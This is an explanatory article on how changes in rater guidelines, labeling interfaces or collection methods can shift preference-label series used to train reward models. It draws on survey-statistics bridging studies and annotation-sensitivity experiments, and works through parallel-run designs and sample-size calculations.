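# Bridging Studies When Labeling Guidelines or Collection Modes Change

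## Series, breaks and how preference data are collected

A bridging study estimates how much of a shift in a statistic comes from a change in how the data are collected. Survey agencies run such studies when they rewrite a questionnaire or move interviews from in person to online. The Current Population Survey, which provides the monthly US unemployment rate, and the General Social Survey, which tracks American attitudes, have both gone through such changes. AI developers face the same problem when they revise the instructions for people who compare chatbot answers.

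Suppose a developer pays people to compare pairs of answers and tracks how often they prefer the more cautious one. In March the share is 54%. On April 1 new instructions take effect, with a longer passage on medical and legal risk, and April's share is 61%. The raters may have come to care more about caution, because a chatbot's terrible medical advice was widely reported in late March. Or the new passage may account for the whole increase. The developer can't tell from the two shares what caused the increase, and more April labels won't help, because they all come from the new instructions.

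The monthly share is a series, meaning the same quantity estimated repeatedly over time. The break is the part of the jump that comes from the change in data collection (survey statisticians usually call it a "discontinuity"). Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008) point out in *Quality procedures for survey transitions* that a redesign can push a series down just as the real quantity goes up, so a flat line across a changeover doesn't rule out a break or a real change.

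### From a rater's choice to a reward model

A preference label records which of two or more model answers a person judged better. Collecting one requires a prompt, the answers, a guideline (the written instructions for judging), an interface and a rater.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is old but unusually well documented. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, usually one typed by a customer, a contractor saw four to nine answers. The contractor scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. Each ranking yielded between six pairs, for four answers, and 36, for nine.

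Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that force a choice, though developers often reduce both to a win or loss before training. Many developers buy their labels from vendors. Buyer and vendor agree on the instructions, which can be intricate and cover many corner cases, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches. AI models now produce much preference data too, but according to Lambert, frontier labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

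The labels train a reward model, whose job is to predict which answers raters will favor. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks answer A is 50%. When A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well.

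So a break in the labels can affect the chatbot's behavior. In a simplified version of the example, every pair has one cautious and one less cautious answer, with a constant gap between their scores. March's 54% then corresponds to a gap of 0.16 in favor of caution, and April's 61% to a gap of 0.45. A reward model trained on equal amounts of data from the two months would learn a gap of 0.30, which is wrong for both sets of instructions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) pooled labels over time, training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training on human feedback can amplify labelers' biases, and there is no obvious reason why a bias that comes from the instructions would be an exception.

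### What belongs to the instrument

The instrument is everything that shapes a recorded answer apart from the person answering and the thing being judged. In a survey, it includes the question wording and the collection mode, which is how answers are gathered, such as by face-to-face interview or web form. In preference labeling, it includes the guideline and the interface. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science because few people have studied how small changes affect what users do.

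The guideline is part of the instrument because how a task is explained affects people's answers. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people who had learned to judge by a particular formula for preferences later recorded preferences closer to that formula. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. They probably do both, in which case a new guideline will change some labels but not others.

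Guidelines change, sometimes a lot. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions "evolved over the course of the project". Contractors were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A contractor choosing between a useful but risky answer and a polite refusal could correctly pick the answer in the first phase and the refusal in the second without changing their mind.

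The items being judged also need to stay the same, and in AI work they tend not to. Lambert explains that developers want labels on answers from their current models because those labels are the most useful for training, so the answers change every time the model does. A change in the raw monthly share could therefore come from the raters, the instrument or the models. *Learning to summarize* checked for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria that labelers apply, by including one fixed kind of comparison in most batches. Workers compared summaries from the same baseline model with reference summaries, and the rate at which they preferred one over the other stayed roughly constant, within noise. This is a proper series and the result is reassuring, though it would not have revealed a change of taste that didn't affect that particular comparison.

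### The measurement model

Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, give a simple model of what a survey records, and it carries over to preference labels:

recorded answer = underlying judgment + instrument bias + random error

A label combines the person's underlying judgment, the instrument's bias, and random error. The bias shifts answers in the same direction each time for everyone who uses the instrument, while the random error varies from answer to answer and averages out to zero. Single labels are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, although some of that disagreement surely comes from people wanting different things from an answer.

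When a label can only be "A" or "B", the equation is better read as describing shares, since a single label can't equal a sum of three numbers. The observed share of "A" labels equals the share you would see if the instrument didn't bias people toward either answer, plus the instrument's bias, plus noise.

Averaging over enough raters removes the noise but not the bias. Van den Brakel and colleagues note that even a survey of the entire population would yield the true value plus the bias. This is why collecting more labels did not help with the April puzzle.

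Now write u for the average judgment and b for the bias, and compare two months under the same guideline:

[u(March) + b(old)] − [u(February) + b(old)] = u(March) − u(February)

The bias drops out. If the old guideline inflates the taste for caution by ten points, it does so every month. Every level on the chart is then wrong, the trend is right, and nobody looking at the chart can tell. April is different, because the guideline has changed:

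[u(April) + b(new)] − [u(March) + b(old)] = [u(April) − u(March)] + [b(new) − b(old)]

The real change plus the break equals 7 points, so any two numbers that add up to 7 will satisfy the equation.

Suppose, though, that the developer had kept some raters on the old guideline through April, and that their share was 56%. Because both groups worked in the same month, they have the same u, provided they are alike and large enough for noise not to matter. The break is then the gap between them, b(new) − b(old) = 61 − 56 = 5 points. The other 2 points, from 54 to 56 under the old guideline, are real change.

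The developer still doesn't know b(old) or b(new) individually. The true April share might be 50%, with biases of +6 and +11, or 65%, with biases of −9 and −4. Both possibilities fit the data perfectly, and no amount of side-by-side labeling will distinguish them, because every judgment is collected with some bias. A large break is therefore no evidence that the new guideline is better or worse than the old one. Arguing for either would require an outside standard of what raters really think.

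The model assumes that the bias stays constant as long as the method does, which van den Brakel and colleagues state explicitly when they extend the model over time. This assumption seems reasonable for a questionnaire that interviewers read out word for word, but less so for a labeling project. Ouyang and colleagues answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and a few such answers could change how everyone judges a certain kind of prompt while the written guideline stays the same. A project like that might have a dozen small breaks that no one could date.

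### Reprocessing stored data or collecting again

Some changes of method don't require new answers, because the existing data can be reprocessed. In 2008 European statistical offices adopted a new classification of economic activities, NACE Rev. 2, which changed how firms were assigned to industries but not what they reported. An office that knew each firm's code under both systems could process the same survey data under each and compare the results. Reprocessing still wasn't trivial, because the offices needed extra information about firms to assign the new codes, and some of the new industries could have too few firms in the sample.

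Preference data can be recomputed in the same way when the new rule uses only what raters already recorded. A developer that decides to throw out ties, or to count only strong preferences on an eight-point scale, can apply the new rule to last year's labels and see exactly how far the series moves. If raters ticked a box for answers with invented facts, as the InstructGPT contractors did, the developer can also recompute the series without those answers.

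Reprocessing fails once the change affects what raters would have answered. If the new guideline puts truthfulness above helpfulness, the stored labels don't record what raters would have chosen under it, so someone has to ask raters to judge under both guidelines.

A halfway option is to have raters judge last year's prompts and answers again under the new guideline. This holds the judged material fixed, which survey agencies can't do with last year's respondents, but it is new collection rather than reprocessing. If the raters apply only the new guideline, a difference between this year's judgments and last year's could come from a change in raters' views, the change in guideline, or both. To separate the two, some of the raters need to judge the old pairs under the old guideline too.

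### Parallel runs, and two ways a break arises

A bridging study is any study meant to estimate a break so that old and new data can be compared. The reprocessing of the NACE data is one example. A parallel run is a bridging study that collects data under the old and new instruments over the same period. *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (2024), on a spending survey, sets out the recommended sequence. The agency first tries the new method on a small scale beside the standard one. If no major change appears, it extends the new method to more of the sample, then switches over, keeping only a small part on the old method. This can be awkward in practice because interviewers may have to work with different questionnaires.

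Two Dutch surveys illustrate changing methods with and without a parallel run. In early 2005 a telephone survey about policing ran alongside its planned replacement. In their 2008 paper, van den Brakel and colleagues report a break of about 10% in satisfaction with police performance, large enough that the interior ministry, one of the main users, chose to continue the old survey in 2006. A survey of crime victims changed method at the same time, but there was no money for a parallel run. The estimated number of offences rose sharply and unexpectedly while the same ministry was pursuing a policy to reduce crime. With no old-method figures for 2005, statisticians had to rely on modeling the series.

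A break like the one in the policing survey can come from a selection effect, where different people answer, or a measurement effect, where the same people would answer differently. The old survey reached only people with a listed landline, while its replacement sent interviewers to the homes of everyone else. If people without listed landlines had a different opinion of the police, the average would move without anyone changing their answer. The replacement also had a new questionnaire, and people may well rate the police differently after answering different questions. The Dutch parallel run measured only the two effects combined.

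Rater guidelines can also produce selection effects. According to a December 2024 TechCrunch report relayed by Android Authority, contractors rating Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. Under the old rule, they were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". With the new rule, people who don't code would label some of the hard coding prompts. This could shift a series of preferences on coding answers even if every rater judged exactly as before.

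The remedy depends on which kind of effect is at work. In the Dutch case, the statisticians could correct for differences in who responds by weighting respondents by region, age and whether they had a listed landline. Van den Brakel and colleagues acknowledge that these weights don't correct for people answering differently over the telephone than face to face.

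## How much labels move when instructions or interfaces change

Researchers can isolate a measurement effect by randomly assigning people to label the same items with different instruments. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the instrument. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this for hate speech. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a labeling task. The versions covered the same 3,000 tweets and used the same tutorial, with the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. They differed only in how the questions were arranged.

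### Five versions of one labeling task

| Version | How raters answered | Labeled offensive | Labeled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, ticking whatever applied | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
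| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

A team that moved from version A to version E would see offensive language labels rise by 7.4 points and hate speech labels by 5, even though the tweets and definitions stayed the same. That is about as large as the jump in the March and April example. Kern and colleagues call this effect of the collection method on labels, and on the models trained with them, annotation sensitivity.

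The researchers can't say exactly why version A produced the fewest labels. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them dwell on the distinction. The hate speech option also came first in the list, and the researchers regretted not including a version with the order reversed.

Kern and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which raters labeled 46.6% of tweets hateful when the hate-speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Of the three layouts, the single screen produced the most offensive-language labels in that experiment but the fewest in the 2023 experiment. So even within hate-speech labeling, another study is not a reliable guide to the direction of a break, let alone its size.

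*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reports the spread across the five human versions for the same tweets. The standard deviation was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, while sampling error with 3,000 tweets is under one point. Some of the spread comes from each version having its own 180 or so raters, but the largest gaps are much larger than that would explain.

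Batch length can also affect labels. A follow-up analysis of the five versions, presented at Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* in 2024, found that raters in every version were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive the later it came in their batch. Longer batches could therefore lower a project's share of such labels even if the guideline stayed the same.

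Kern and colleagues then trained models on each version's labels and tested them on the labels from all five versions. They used BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with 2,250 tweets for training and the other 750 for testing. The models performed no better when the training and test labels came from the same version.

However, models trained on version A were the worst at predicting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2% on the combined test set, against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Scores also depended on the test labels, so a developer who replaced only the test set could see a model's score change.

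The training version made less difference to how well the models ranked tweets from least to most offensive. This suggests that the layouts partly moved the line between "offensive" and "not offensive" and left much of the ordering intact. If so, the finding may not apply to reward models, which learn from comparisons and have no such line. Training a reward model on each version's preference labels would test this.

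### Guidelines and the people who follow them

Kern's team kept the definitions fixed, but Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) varied the guideline in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*. People from four demographic backgrounds labeled arguments in the same documents, following four different guidelines. The gaps between the groups varied widely with the guideline. Group characteristics already described by sociologists explained this variation, but task difficulty did not.

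This complicates the simple model, in which a guideline has one bias, b. If groups respond differently to a guideline, the break depends on who is rating. Suppose a new guideline raises the share preferring cautious answers by 8 points in one group of raters and by 2 points in another. If the pool is split evenly between them, the break is 5 points. If the vendor's next cohort is 80% from the first group, the break is 6.8 points, and a correction of 5 is 1.8 points too small. Argument labeling is very different from choosing between chatbot answers, and the experiment covered few items, though with many labels on each. But preferences about medical caution or political neutrality seem at least as likely to differ between groups.

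Developers often revise a guideline by making it longer. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites evidence that guidelines with different levels of detail produce significantly different labels, and that more detail doesn't necessarily help. None of the earlier studies it reviews changed only the definition and kept the articles, interface and raters the same. This literature therefore gives developers good reason to expect a longer guideline to change their labels, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the change that they could apply to preference labels.

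*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested a much smaller change in preference labeling by varying the wording of the question on the screen. Participants compared two paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. One group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly toward the path with the higher immediate score. The question about decision-making had no significant effect.

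With only nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a follow-up with ten people per group and a less predictable grid, a question designed to push people toward one way of judging had no significant effect in that direction but pushed them significantly toward another. Rewording a question may therefore move labels in ways developers didn't intend. The experiment measured how well choices fit certain formulas, though, so its results don't translate into points on a monthly share.

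### Scoring answers or comparing them

A rater can score each answer separately or choose between two answers side by side. A developer can turn scores into preferences by treating the higher-scoring answer as the winner, but this doesn't make the two methods interchangeable.

Recent experiments with AI judges suggest that scoring answers separately and comparing them directly give different results. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gave five AI judges 403 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer made appropriate use of what the chatbot knew about the user and the other didn't. When the judges scored answers separately from 1 to 5, they scored the better answer higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and scored the worse answer higher in about 1%. When they compared the answers directly, they chose the better one in 89.0% of pairs and the worse one in 11%. Forcing a choice turned most of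 the ties into correct preferences and the rest into errors.

Comparing answers seems to magnify small differences between them, relevant or not. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that AI judges comparing two answers were more easily swayed by distractions such as verbosity and an assertive tone than judges scoring each answer alone. The problem was worst when the answers were similar in quality. Switching from scores to comparisons could therefore raise the apparent preference for assertive answers even if the judges' standards stayed the same.

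In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 and, independently, human comparisons of the same answers. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, an early and rather weak chatbot. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct comparison for 59.4% of the 500 pairs.

Most of the mismatches between scores and comparisons involved a tie under one method and a preference under the other. The two methods favored opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs. People also disagree with one another when they use the same method. In a separate check on comparisons, one person's choice matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. With the same half credit, scores and comparisons agree about 63% of the time. The two checks aren't perfectly comparable, but much of the inconsistency between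 methods looks like ordinary disagreement between raters.

The tie rate is better evidence of a break. Scoring answers separately produced ties in 40.8% of pairs, while comparing them directly produced ties in 30.9%. *PersEvalBench* later found that ties were also common when AI judges scored answers separately, so this effect has some support beyond one early chatbot. A developer tracking how often raters see no difference between two answers would record a drop of about 10 percentage points after switching from scores to comparisons.

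Bansal and colleagues also found a shift in win rates, which developers watch more closely. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by an AI, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. Human raters then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When the raters made direct comparisons, the reward model trained on comparisons improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When the raters gave scores, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. The comparison-trained model's clear lead disappeared when raters gave scores, although with only 553 prompts, the remaining difference is too small to show that the ranking reversed.

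### What else is on the screen

The order in which answers are shown can affect which one wins. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four AI judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate claims. Showing each pair in both orders balances out the effect. If an interface update stopped shuffling the answers, no single correction would repair the data, because the advantage varied by system and reached 25 points for one.

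Extra information on the screen can also change people's choices. In another part of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with about 40 people per group, some participants saw a number beside each path. One group saw the path's total score, and another saw how far the path fell short of the best possible decisions. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices shifted toward agreeing with whichever one they saw. A labeling screen that starts to display a safety score or a fact-checking result might have a similar effect, although text answers leave more room for a rater to disagree with the number. Lambert mentions that people may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, in which case a change in response speed could also affect labels.

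People who design new comparison screens usually want to know whether the screens improve feedback, rather than whether they shift the average label. *DxHF* (2025) compared feedback from a standard screen with feedback from one that breaks answers into smaller parts. Each crowd worker used both screens, in an order balanced across workers. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten experts judge simulated behavior in groups and in pairs. The experts found the group screen more efficient and useful, but the study was too small for statistical significance. A screen could do well in both kinds of test and still cause a large break between old and new labels.

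### Shifts in the average and changes in agreement

So far the outcome has mostly been an average, such as the share of tweets that raters call offensive. A new instrument can also change how much raters agree without changing the average. If 60% of labels favor the cautious answer, the raters might be unanimous on every pair, or they might split 60–40 on every pair.

*CQA-Eval* (2025) mainly provides evidence about agreement and annotation time. Experts judged long answers to medical questions either as a whole or in finer detail. Judging an answer as a whole took about 239 seconds, and the detailed method took about 460. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was low under both methods. When the experts judged only three sentences from each answer, the detailed method took about as long as judging whole answers, with no loss of agreement. These results could help a developer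 choose between the methods, but they don't measure how much a data series would shift after a switch.

Agreement and the average can also change together, as they did in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) when raters saw labels suggested by an AI. In this preregistered experiment with 410 raters, five people labeled each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines. A majority applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with them.

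Agreement also rose sharply when the interface highlighted the AI's labels in advance. All five raters endorsed 38% of those labels, compared with 8% without help. A manager looking only at agreement would probably have called this an improvement. The AI's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, because Schroeder and colleagues were now grading it against labels it had influenced. The raters didn't work any faster. A preference screen with a preselected winner would similarly encourage raters to accept the suggestion, although choosing between answers is a different task from labeling themes in a conversation.

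Noise can also shift the average, because random labels pull a share toward 50% unless it is already there. Suppose 70% of careful judgments favor the cautious answer, but a fifth of all labels are coin flips. The recorded share is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%. If a clearer guideline halves the number of coin flips, the share rises to 68%, a 2-point break even though nobody's view of caution has changed.

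Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some preference labels are like this, because people answer even when they have no real opinion. Inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback also leaned in particular directions, which makes it worse than random noise. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who starts filtering out unreliable raters partway through a series, even as routine quality control, may therefore cause a break larger than any in Kern's experiment. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable preferences. The risk is greater for contested questions of value.

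### When the rater is an AI

AI raters can be very consistent under one set of instructions and still change their labels substantially under a new one. Reiter and colleagues had seven models label Kern's 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, running each combination three times. The median agreement between repeated runs was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When the design changed, it fell to 0.76. In the designs most comparable to the human ones, the standard deviation of the label share was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, both higher than for human raters.

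Prompt edits that look harmless can also have large effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested a prompt about investors and found that restructuring its clauses without changing the meaning moved the labels by 8 to 28 points relative to other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by only about 3 points, which could have been chance. Tidying up an AI judge's instructions may therefore cause a bigger break in the labels than rewriting a human guideline.

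Reiter and colleagues give developers a good reason not to use AI raters to predict the break that a new guideline will cause in people's labels. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that AI models labeled offensive by 2.7 points.

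## How a parallel run measures a break

A developer can't take the size of a break from another study, so it has to run the old and new guidelines side by side. In the March and April example, this gave the exact break only because the example left out random error. A real run gives an estimate, and its quality depends on how many labels the developer collects and how it divides them between the guidelines.

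### Splitting the change into two parts

A parallel run leaves the developer with three shares. "Old then" comes from the old guideline before the change, while "old now" and "new now" come from the two guidelines during the run. The total change splits like this:

new now − old then = (new now − old now) + (old now − old then)

This holds for any three numbers because "old now" cancels out on the right-hand side. In a well-designed run, the first bracket is the break and the second is everything else that changed between the two periods.

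Suppose each share comes from 2,000 independent labels, and raters prefer the cautious answer 58% of the time (old then), 61% (old now) and 66% (new now). The total change of 8 points splits into a break of 5 and another 3 points of change. Both figures have a standard error, which is the typical size of the random error. For the difference between two shares p and q, with n labels behind each, it is:

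standard error = √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n)

The standard error of the break is √((0.61 × 0.39 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 2,000), or about 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 2 to 8 points. The developer can be confident that there is a break, but not that it is close to 5 points.

The remaining 3 points have a standard error of about 1.55, so they fall just short of the 3.04 points (1.96 standard errors) needed for significance at the 5% level. Something else may still have changed, since 3 points is the best estimate and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 6.

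Both parts use "old now", so their errors are linked. If the true share under the old guideline was 60% but the run happened to measure 61%, the estimate of the break is a point too low and the estimate of the other change is a point too high. Extra labels under the old guideline during the run therefore make both estimates more precise.

The second bracket may include changes in the raters, prompts and models as well as a change in views. The developer can't correct for this during the run because the earlier labels already exist. To isolate a change in views, the developer needs a stable group of raters and a fixed set of answers in both periods.

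The break also depends on the mix of prompts in the run. Suppose the new guideline only affects medical prompts, which make up 20% of the run. A 5-point break overall then means a 25-point break on medical prompts. If medical prompts later grow to 40% of the total, the overall break doubles to 10 points.

### Random assignment and blocking

The first bracket equals the break only if the old and new arms of the run differ in nothing but the instrument. Random assignment achieves this on average. If a developer instead trains new hires on the new guideline and leaves its experienced raters on the old one, it can't separate the effect of the guideline from the effect of experience.

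The study should randomly assign raters before any of them sees the new guideline, and the analysis should keep every rater in their original arm. If a longer guideline leads raters to skip more of the hard prompts, they will probably do the same after the switch, so the measured break should include the resulting selection effect.

Random assignment can still produce unbalanced groups by chance. *Design and Analysis of Experiments Embedded in Sample Surveys* (Van den Brakel and Renssen, 1998) describes an experiment with new carpooling questions in which a few people who had traveled extremely far were assigned to the small experimental group. The standard significance test showed a highly significant effect, but tests less sensitive to extreme values showed none. A single preference label can't be extreme in this way, but a rater who supplies a fifth of the labels in a small group could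 distort the comparison just as badly.

Blocking reduces the effect of chance on the comparison. The developer sorts the prompts into similar groups, or blocks, and then randomizes within each block so that both arms get the same mix. Suppose half the prompts are medical, and raters choose the cautious answer on 75% of the medical prompts and 35% of the others. The variance of a single label is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 overall but averages 0.2075 within the blocks. Blocking removes the difference between medical and other prompts from the error, so the developer needs about 16% fewer labels for the same precision.

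### How many labels each arm needs

Before the run, the developer has to choose the smallest break worth detecting, d. It also has to choose a significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when there is no break, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a break of size d. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the formula is:

labels per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / d²

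When both shares are near 55%, detecting a break of 2 points takes about 9,700 labels per arm, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 1,550. Halving the size of the break to be detected quadruples the number of labels needed. With 2,000 labels per arm, as in the example, the developer had an 80% chance of detecting a break of 4.4 points.

The formula assumes arms of equal size, but the old arm often has a fixed size because it also produces the regular figures, so only the new arm can grow. Van den Brakel and colleagues (2008) give a formula for this case. Detecting a 2-point difference with an old arm of 20,000 labels requires about 6,400 labels in the new arm. However large the old arm is, the new arm needs at least about 4,900 labels, because its random error remains. If the old arm has fewer than about 4,900 labels, no new arm is large enough.

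The Dutch policing survey shows how the smaller sample can dominate the error in a measured break. In 2005, about 52,500 people answered the old survey and just over 5,000 answered the new one. Satisfaction with the police was 61.8% in the old survey, with a standard error of 0.6 points, and 52.4% in the new one, with a standard error of 1.4. The difference of 9.4 points had a standard error of 1.55, most of it from the new survey. In 2006, both surveys had more than 20,000 respondents, and the difference was 8.3 points with a standard error of 1.0. The two estimates agree within their errors, which is some reassurance that the first was not due to chance.

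An agency can gain precision cheaply by making the parallel run longer. Van den Brakel and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that the regular survey keeps adding to the old arm at no extra cost. The agency can therefore spread the same number of new interviews over more months and compare them with a larger old arm. The gain is limited, though, for the reason just given.

### Labeling the same answers in both arms

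Survey agencies can rarely interview someone under both methods as if for the first time. A developer can easily have two raters label the same pair of answers, one under each guideline. When the two labels agree, that pair adds nothing to the difference between the arms. The estimated break is the share of pairs that moved toward the cautious answer minus the share that moved away from it, so the random error comes from pairs on which the two raters disagree:

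answer pairs needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of pairs with disagreement) / d²

The InstructGPT contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. If raters with different guidelines disagreed equally often, the developer would need about 5,300 labels per arm instead of 9,700 to detect a 2-point difference, and about 850 instead of 1,550 to detect a 5-point difference. A new guideline would probably cause some extra disagreement, but even at 35%, the developer would need about 6,900 labels per arm to detect a 2-point difference, still well below 9,700.

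Researchers can also reverse the calculation to find the smallest effect a given design could have detected. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, gives this for paired results as roughly 2.8 times the standard deviation of the differences, divided by the square root of the number of differences. If both arms label the same 2,000 answer pairs and disagree on 27% of them, the smallest detectable effect is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.4 if they label different pairs.

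The drawback is that every pair uses two labels. A developer that also wants to train a reward model on the data would often prefer to label twice as many pairs once each.

### Randomizing raters or single items

The calculations so far treat labels as independent, but each rater supplies many of them, and a rater who leans toward caution on one prompt probably does so on the next. If the developer assigns each rater to only one arm, that tendency affects only that arm's labels.

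The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between raters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains ρ in the same way for texts by the same author. Multiplying the number of independent labels required by the design effect gives the number the developer needs. With 100 labels per rater and a ρ of only 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 29,000 labels per arm instead of 9,700.

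Giving each rater more work helps surprisingly little. This table shows how many raters each arm needs to detect a 5-point break:

| Labels per rater | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 108 | 152 |
| 100 | 31 | 47 | 93 |
| 500 | 19 | 35 | 81 |

About 40 contractors labeled data for InstructGPT. With 20 in each arm and ρ of 0.02, the developer could reliably detect only breaks of about 6 points or more, even with unlimited labels.

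Nobody can yet say which column applies because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), no one has directly measured this correlation among raters of chatbot answers. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of people rating AI-chosen emojis, suggests that it can be large. Differences between raters accounted for 29% of the random variance, and removing one of the three raters could change which AI model came first. The 29% figure is probably too high for preference labels. A generous rater gives everything high scores, and this generosity cancels out when they choose between two answers, although a leaning toward caution does not.

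In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many labels it takes to distinguish an AI model from a deliberately degraded copy. They based the simulations on a large set of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulations kept each batch's raters together, the number of labels needed rose two- to fivefold. The study compared models, but a comparison of guidelines will also overstate its statistical power if it ignores who supplied each label.

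Repeated prompts may matter less. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that grouping votes by prompt made almost no difference in data from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, because visitors rarely reused a prompt. But the paper's formula implies that labels from a single group are never worth more than 1/ρ independent labels, where ρ is the correlation between labels in the group. Suppose a developer gives the old guideline to one vendor and the new guideline to another, and labels from the same vendor have a correlation of 0.01. Each arm is then worth at most 100 independent labels, even if it contains a million.

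To avoid these problems, the developer can have every rater work under both instruments and randomize which items they rate under each. Each rater then serves as a block, so their general leaning cancels out of the comparison. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston note in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that repeated measurements can make survey experiments more precise, but researchers rarely use them for fear of changing the results.

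Carryover is a reasonable concern for guidelines, because a rater who has just read a long passage on medical risk can't forget it when the next item falls under the old guideline. If the passage had half its effect on those old-guideline items, a true break of 5 points would look like 2.5, and extra labels would not correct this. Raters can switch between interfaces more easily because they see the old screen again. So it makes sense to randomize items within raters for most interface changes, and to randomize whole raters for a new guideline, despite the cost.

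Randomizing whole raters can make it hard to separate the effect of a new method from the effect of training raters to use it. In an experiment in the Dutch Labour Force Survey, Statistics Netherlands tested whether a personal calendar would help people remember past events. It randomly chose some interviewers to use the calendar and gave them special training. Their respondents made significantly fewer memory errors, but according to van den Brakel and Renssen, the training may have made the interviewers more motivated or attentive. Nobody could separate this from the effect of the calendar.

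Raters who get a training session on a new guideline may also become more careful. The developer could give raters in the old arm a refresher of equal length, although that arm would then differ slightly from the old series. Where possible, raters should not know that they are in an experiment. If knowing is likely to change their behavior, Van den Brakel and Renssen accept some loss of precision to keep them unaware, because a less precise comparison does less harm than a bias in one arm. Taking part in a side study can itself change answers, and this parallel-run effect complicated the redesign of the Current Population Survey.

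### Measuring all changes together or separately

Developers often change several things at once, such as the guideline and the interface. A two-arm run then compares the old guideline on the old interface with the new guideline on the new interface. This measures the whole break, which the developer needs to connect the two series, but it doesn't show which change caused the break.

Statistics Netherlands accepted this limitation in 1992, when it ran two crime surveys side by side for a year, both at full size. The new survey had different wording and more topics, ran all year instead of only in January and February, and interviewed up to two people per household instead of one. Many crime figures were significantly higher in the new survey. The agency could use the results to adjust its crime trends, but it couldn't tell which of the changes had caused the differences.

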